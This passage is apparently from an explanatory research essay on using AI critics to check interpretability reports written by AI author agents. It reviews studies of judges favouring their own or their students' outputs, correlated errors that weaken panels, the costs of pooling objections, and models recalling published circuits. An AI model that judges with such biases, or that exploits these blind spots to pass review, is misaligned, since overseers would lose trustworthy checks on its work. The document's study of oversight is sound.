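The models favour the same answers in both rows, yet their CAPA score rises from almost 0 to almost 1. Instruction tuning often makes models more confident, which would raise CAPA even if their favourite answers stayed the same. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when the measure ignored probabilities, so confidence doesn't explain that trend. But the Mamba comparison uses the probabilities, and its low scores for base models may understate how often those models favour the same wrong answer.

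### What happens when one model learns from another?

Companies often train models on text written by other models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a judge favour its "students", the models trained on its outputs. They gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then trained an identical copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' work. The students differed only in their training answers, so this is the strongest causal evidence for any of the six causes.

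The preference leakage score measures how far a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of two judges' ratings of that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the student's score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The final score is the average of the scores for the two judges' students.

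| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The judge had trained the model that wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

These scores come from tests with GPT and Gemini. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the models. The effect increased with the share of training data that came from the judge and was smallest on mathematical questions.

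The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their students, but a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping their meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. This suggests that much of the preference came from style.

A critic might similarly be too lenient toward an author agent that was trained on its output. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether an agent was trained this way, because developers rarely disclose their training data. However, Li and colleagues measured which answer a judge preferred, and a critic that favors a report's style may still notice a missing control.

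### Do models favour their own work?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models favour their own news summaries, and that this preference is linked to recognising their own writing. Later researchers found self-preference on other tasks, but they often couldn't separate it from poor judgement. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and so choose its own bad answer by mistake.

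In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and checked whether the judge was just as likely to choose it. Self-preference is only the extent to which the judge chose its own worse answer more often than the other model's.

On one of the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries an average vote of 49% and other models' worse summaries 67%, so it showed no self-preference. The results for GPT-3.5 and for a second news dataset were similar. Each test used only 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which were worse.

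Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and that excess was spread very unevenly. On a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42% of the time. Larger models tended to show more self-preference, and having judges reason first did not reliably reduce it.

Another possibility is that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites earlier research in which models gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, meaning text that a model can predict more easily. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. It reports a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own outputs. Among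 the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.03 for medical answers but 1.48 for code, so familiarity doesn't explain the preference for code. When judges recognised code as their own, the ratio was 1.88. The judges marked answers against a list of criteria, which is close to what MechEvalAgent does.

A judge can also favour a similar model for reasons other than style. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Across all the judges, similarity predicted higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

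Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues use this to explain a similar result, in which judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. If a critic and an author agent make the same mistake about attention heads, rewriting the report in a neutral style won't expose it.

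### How the report shapes the critique

Even unrelated models share a framing once the critic reads the author agent's report, which defines the question, names the components and presents the experiments. If the author agent argues that an ablation effect is small enough to ignore, the critic may dispute the size of the effect without considering whether a backup head was compensating.

Ali provides indirect evidence that a shared input can make errors occur together. When a single model answered questions independently, Ali detected no pattern in which questions it got wrong together. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Worked examples are very different from a mechanism report, so this shows only that such an effect is possible.

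MechEvalAgent's rerun only partly avoids the problem, because it may omit the same alternative explanations as the author's plan. Researchers could measure the effect by giving one critic the full report and another only the research question and the network, then comparing which planted errors each finds.

### The circuit that both models remembered

The clearest case in interpretability is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both recalled it when Haklay and colleagues asked them about it. Claude, their author agent, placed 16 heads in the correct groups, including all three Name Movers, but wrongly added heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the Duplicate Token Heads.

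GPT-5, their scorer, reproduced less of the circuit from memory. It left out one Name Mover and described two Duplicate Token Heads as previous-token heads, which attend to the word just before the current one. Both models had clearly learned about the circuit, but they didn't make the same mistakes.

Claude never said that it recognised the task, so without that direct question, the researchers might have thought its explanations came entirely from the experiments.

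Khan and colleagues left famous circuits such as IOI out of their benchmark, but a model could still guess how the remaining circuits work. Claude said it did not recognise a less well-known circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but it outlined an algorithm much like the published one from a single example. A critic could likewise accept a claim about a mechanism because it matches how the critic expects such a circuit to work.

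To see how far Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The agent receives the real results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Its accuracy barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially, so it wasn't relying on recall alone.

An agent that used only the evidence could also produce the flat part of the curve, so that part alone doesn't show that the agent relied on memory. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the right name, and the shuffle moves that 80% to a random word. At α = 0.6, the right name keeps 32% and the random word gets 48%, so in any one sentence the random word looks more important. But if each sentence is shuffled separately, the random word changes from sentence to sentence while the right name always gets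 about a third of the attention, so an agent comparing 20 sentences could still find the pattern. At α = 0.9, the right name keeps only 8%.

An agent that partly remembered the circuit could produce the same curve, because weak evidence might be enough to confirm what it already suspected. So the experiment can't show how much the agent relied on memory and how much on the evidence. A more decisive test would ask the agent about one head but give it clean results from another. An agent relying on memory would describe the head it was asked about, while one following the evidence would describe the head that produced the results.

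### When the published label is doubtful

Shared knowledge does more harm when the literature is wrong. The "previous-token" label for a head in Pythia-160M fitted only 42% of ordinary text samples. The label could still be reasonable for the IOI sentences that the original researchers studied, but a critic would be wrong to assume that it describes the head's behaviour everywhere.

Haklay and colleagues found similar problems in the box-tracking circuit. The original study had labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the sentence. Across 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. But swapping in a head's activity from another prompt rarely raised the correct object's probability, so few of the heads seemed to suppress the correct answer.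 The label is probably too broad for the group, though it fits some heads well.

A critic trained on these papers might accept an author agent's claim because the claim repeats a familiar label. This is an inference, since Haklay and colleagues didn't ask a critic to review such claims. There is some reason for optimism, because their author agent ran its own experiments on the Pythia head and didn't consistently find the published pattern. A critic that only reads the report would have no such results to check the label against.

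Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model on the same text, but adding papers that contain a known false label to only one copy's training data. Both copies would then review reports that repeat the label. If only the copy trained on those papers accepted it, the training text would be the cause. Li and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design, but it would need to measure which false claims a critic accepts instead of which answers a judge prefers.

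## What do additional critics add?

Studies of whether adding critics helps have produced different results, mainly because they combined the models in different ways. In one study, nine models voted on each question and did no better than the best of them alone. In tests with planted errors, pooling several critics' objections found clearly more of the errors than the best critic did alone. A vote works only if most of the models are right, but a pool of objections catches a fault if just one critic notices it.

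### Nine judges, two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each example, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

To measure how much the judges duplicated one another, Kohli calculated the panel's effective number of votes. This is the number of independent judges whose average would be as stable as the panel's. If each judge's errors have variance v, and φ is the average error correlation between pairs of judges, the average of k judges has variance

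(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average of n independent judges has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges on the first dataset was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges soon makes almost no difference.

| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
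| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 2.6 |

The effective number of votes doesn't measure a panel's accuracy, so Kohli simulated panels whose judges made the same kinds of error at the same rates as the real judges, but independently of one another.

| Dataset | Best judge | Vote of nine | Simulated independent vote | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 22.0 points |
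| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 7.6 points |

The best judge is a demanding comparison for voting, because identifying that judge requires an answer key. The average judge scored about 67.5% on MNLI, so voting was still 4.5 points better than picking a judge at random.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Weighting the judges more cleverly closed at most 11% of the shortfall, and having them reason step by step slightly increased the correlation between their errors.

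Kohli deliberately included many examples on which people disagree, so some "errors" are reasonable minority readings. But even on the 179 examples where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 effective votes. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of code review, found that the best voting combination chosen in advance only tied with the strongest single reviewer, at 73.5%. Nobody has measured effective votes for judgements about mechanism claims.

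### Why pooling finds more faults

Suppose that each critic notices 40% of the faults in a report and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound claims, and that the critics' errors are independent.

| Rule for upholding an objection | Faults found | Sound claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 40% | 10% |
| At least two of three critics | 35% | 3% |
| Any of three critics | 78% | 27% |
| At least five of nine critics | 27% | 0.1% |
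| Any of nine critics | 99% | 61% |

Voting lowers recall here because most critics miss any given fault. Kohli's judges, by contrast, had to answer every question and were usually right. Correlated errors would reduce the gains from pooling the critics' findings, but the pooled findings always include at least as many faults as the best critic found.

In Nguyen and colleagues' planted-error test, six models together caught 83.3% of the errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. In Litvak's test, pooling every system raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. Neither study measured how many wrong objections the pool contained.

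In Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature* papers, one AI reviewer made 26.9% of the human reviewers' criticisms, and three together made 46.3%. If each reviewer had an independent 26.9% chance of making any given criticism, three would have made about 61% (1 − 0.731³). Overlap between the AI reviewers' criticisms therefore removed much of the possible gain.

It is less clear whether the additional critic has to be a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4. The second reviewer may have helped because it was different, because it was better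 at the task, or both.

Running the same model again helps only if its answers vary. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors. But in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) found that one model's recall on short programs rose from 10.7% after one check to 30.0% after eight. A second model, set to answer with as little randomness as possible, changed its verdict between runs on only 3 of 110 defective programs.

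### The price of pooling

More checks also produce more wrong objections. The eight checks in Dong's study flagged 16.0% of correct programs. Twenty checks by models from three families found 48.2% of the defective programs but flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. In a batch of 100 programs, 20 of them defective, the extra twelve checks would find about 4 more defective programs and wrongly flag 16 more correct ones.

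At worst, a pool of critics objects to nearly everything. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) compared two ways of combining four AI agents that looked for security flaws in Python code.

| Rule | Flawed code flagged | Safe code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 37.7% | 35.3% |
| Any agent objects | 82.7% | 85.0% |

The pool had a recall of 82.7%, but it flagged safe code slightly more often than flawed code, so its objections would not have helped a judge tell the two apart. In another code-review test, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the models mostly found the same bugs, and adding a second model lowered F1 from 0.365 to between 0.304 and 0.333.

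One compromise is to keep only objections that recur. *PROBE* (2026) describes this approach for coding agents that search software for bugs. Keeping only bugs found in at least n runs raises precision and lowers recall as n increases. But a mistake shared by all runs will still pass this filter.

Another approach is to check the pooled objections before a judge reads them. The Skepthical system from Zubeldia and colleagues merges reviews from several companies' models and checks the objections where it can. On astrophysics papers without planted errors, 2.8% of its objections were false. GPT-5.5 with a short checklist caught almost as many planted errors (68.9% compared with Skepthical's 70.6%), but 17.1% of its objections were false. The comparison somewhat favours Skepthical, because the researchers used its own mathematics checker to decide which mathematical objections were false. With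 longer instructions, only 3.4% of GPT-5.5's objections were false, but it caught fewer of the planted errors (61.3%).

Adding critics doesn't help when they all miss the same fault. Forty checks by six model families all missed 32 of Dong's 110 defective programs. Two AI raters judged that for 25 of those 32, the written instructions didn't make clear what the program should do. More critics are unlikely to help with such cases, just as they can't determine whether an attention head "carries the information" if the report doesn't define that phrase.

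Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that omissions were the hardest type of error for all the models it tested. Adding more critics may therefore do little to help find a missing control.

### When several models give the same explanation

Agreement could also be evidence that an explanation is right. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses it this way to check explanations of features found by a sparse autoencoder. For each of 16,384 features from Google's Gemma-2-9b, three models (versions of Llama, GPT and Gemini) described what made the feature active, and the tool grouped phrases with similar meanings.

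Each model has one unit of weight, divided equally among its phrases. The consensus score is

(1/3) × sum over groups of [(models in the group − 1) / 2 × total weight of the group's phrases]

Suppose a feature responds to words such as "station" and "static". The first model writes "words beginning with sta" and "railway terms", the second writes only "words beginning with sta", and the third writes "waiting areas". The shared group has a weight of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and contains two models, so it contributes 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. The other phrases contribute nothing because only one model wrote each. The score is 0.75 / 3, or 0.25. It would be 1 if all three models gave the same description.

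DECODE shows this score beside the text that activates the feature and several measures of how well each explanation predicts the feature's activity. A researcher can then decide what went wrong. If the text has no visible pattern and the models disagree, the autoencoder has probably produced a noisy feature, and rewriting the explanation won't help. If the text has a pattern that none of the models mentioned, the problem is in the explanations. Three experts used the tool, and all concluded that noisy features were the most common problem.

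The second diagnosis depends on a person noticing what all three models overlooked. Agreement among the models can't reveal a mistake they share, and Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases. They added the predictive measures partly for this reason, but two of the three relied on Llama, which had also written one of the explanations.

Those measures missed many faults. When the researchers labelled features using automatic scores alone, they accepted 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. The experts identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. This comparison does not test consensus, and the study gives no error rate for explanations on which all three models agreed. The labels treated as correct are also uncertain, because one of the researchers assigned them with help from Claude.

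Some faults don't show up in the explanations of individual features, even when every explanation is accurate. In one autoencoder, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta" except "state", and another responded only to "state". Each had a reasonable description, but the autoencoder had split one pattern in an arbitrary place. An expert noticed this by comparing the two features.

Combining the three experts' work raised F1 from about 0.4 for each expert to 0.62, mostly because together they had labelled more features by hand. Each expert had labelled about 90 features, and a classifier had guessed the rest. Replacing those guesses with another expert's hand labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions. Majority votes produced a net gain of only 9, although just 33 features had more than one hand label.

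### Changing what the critic sees or does

Kohli's formula suggests that making critics less alike helps more than adding critics. Doubling the panel from 9 judges to 18 would raise its effective votes only from 2.2 to 2.4. Keeping 9 judges but halving the correlation between them, to about 0.2, would raise effective votes to 3.5. Choosing critics from different companies does little to reduce the correlation, so the critics may need different evidence or methods.

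Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test supports combining critics that use different methods. Skepthical, which ran fixed checks, and Claude Code, which wrote its own scripts, were among the best critics in the test. On numerical and citation errors, whether one critic caught an error was almost uncorrelated with whether the other did (about 0.04). If their misses on numerical errors were independent, the two together would have caught about 98% of those errors, compared with 80% and 91% separately. However, the test included only 45 errors of each type, and Skepthical also used other companies' models.

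Dong compared an AI critic with an ordinary program that checked datasets against their documentation. Of 140 faulty items, the program flagged 92, the critic flagged 65, and at least one of them flagged 112. Both flagged 45, close to the 43 we would expect if their successes were independent. The critic also flagged 2.9% of the clean items, while the program flagged none.

#### Withholding the author's conclusion

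A critic that forms its own view first might be less likely to adopt the author agent's mistake, but the direct evidence for this is weak. Claude was slightly better at finding the errors Song planted when it reviewed its work in a fresh session (F1 of 28.6%) than in the session where it had written the work (27.1%), but the difference was not significant. Song also hid the original request from outside reviewers, which is different from hiding the author's conclusion. This raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker models and lowered it by 0.2 points for the strongest. Song did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

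The DECODE study offers one example from interpretability. A human expert read the models' shared description of a feature, "missing", before reading the text. The expert found few matches for that idea and rejected the explanation, but later saw that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed it. This expert reversed two other labels in a similar way. The two experts who read the text first did not have this problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend showing the evidence before the consensus, which is sensible, though based on only three experts.

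#### Asking for rival hypotheses first

There is no direct evidence yet on whether critics do better if they list other explanations before reading a report. To do this, a critic could first receive only the research question and the model's behaviour, then write down several possible mechanisms and an experiment to distinguish between them. It would then check whether the report rules out each alternative.

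A critic's list of hypotheses would serve as a checklist, but a critic that learned from the same papers as the author agent may miss the same explanation the agent missed. A fair test would give two copies of one critic the same reports and the same computing time, and ask only one of them to list hypotheses first.

Changing the critic's instructions can have a large effect. Dong added a sentence telling the critic to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover. Recall rose by 30.9 points and false alarms on correct programs by 20.7. Going from eight checks to twenty had raised false alarms by about as much (20.0 points) but recall by only 18.2.

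#### Running new experiments

Tools can help a critic even when the model and its instructions stay the same. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, letting Claude run code raised its recall on astrophysics papers by 12 points for numerical errors and 16 points for mathematical ones. Running code made no significant difference on machine-learning papers, which had fewer numbers and equations to check.

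Checks written in code also miss some errors. Dong's automatic check compared the numbers in a report with the results file and the run log. It caught all 49 reports in which these disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in all three. The AI critic flagged 23 of those 25.

A new experiment, such as swapping the names in the Mary-and-John sentences, could reveal more than a rerun, because the network's output doesn't depend on what the author agent or the critic learned in training. Researchers have not measured how often critics design such experiments well, or how many false mechanism claims those experiments expose.

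#### Testing critics on known circuits

Researchers need cases with known answers to test which of these changes work. The benchmark that Khan and colleagues used for author agents would be a good starting point, since each of its small networks implements a known program. A compiler builds each network from its program, and further training makes the weights look more like those of an ordinary model while preserving the intended circuit.

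Researchers could test critics by planting false claims in reports on these circuits, such as that a head attends only to the letter x when it attends evenly to every letter. They could then measure what share of the false claims each critic catches, count its wrong objections, and identify the false claims that every critic accepts. No one has published results of this kind for critics.

New circuits would be safer test cases than famous ones, because Haklay and colleagues showed that a model can remember a published circuit. Success on small networks might still not carry over to large ones, as Gemini's results in Khan and colleagues' study showed.

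#### Adding one human reviewer

The evidence for adding a human critic is stronger, though it comes from a study of peer review. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of criticisms from an AI and a human reviewer matched 5% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs from two AI reviewers. Three AI reviewers together missed about 41% of the human criticisms that experts had rated correct, important and well supported.

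People also raise different kinds of objection than AI reviewers do. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its scope, novelty or motivation. They raised about nine such concerns per paper that none of the AI systems raised. Many of these don't affect whether a claim about a mechanism is true, since a report can be correct without being novel. But a reviewer who considers the whole study may be more likely to ask whether its experiments could answer the question.

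In the MechEvalAgent study, human experts also found failures that the critic missed. If an expert doesn't have time for a full review, the critics could check the code and numbers first so the expert can look for alternative explanations and missing controls.
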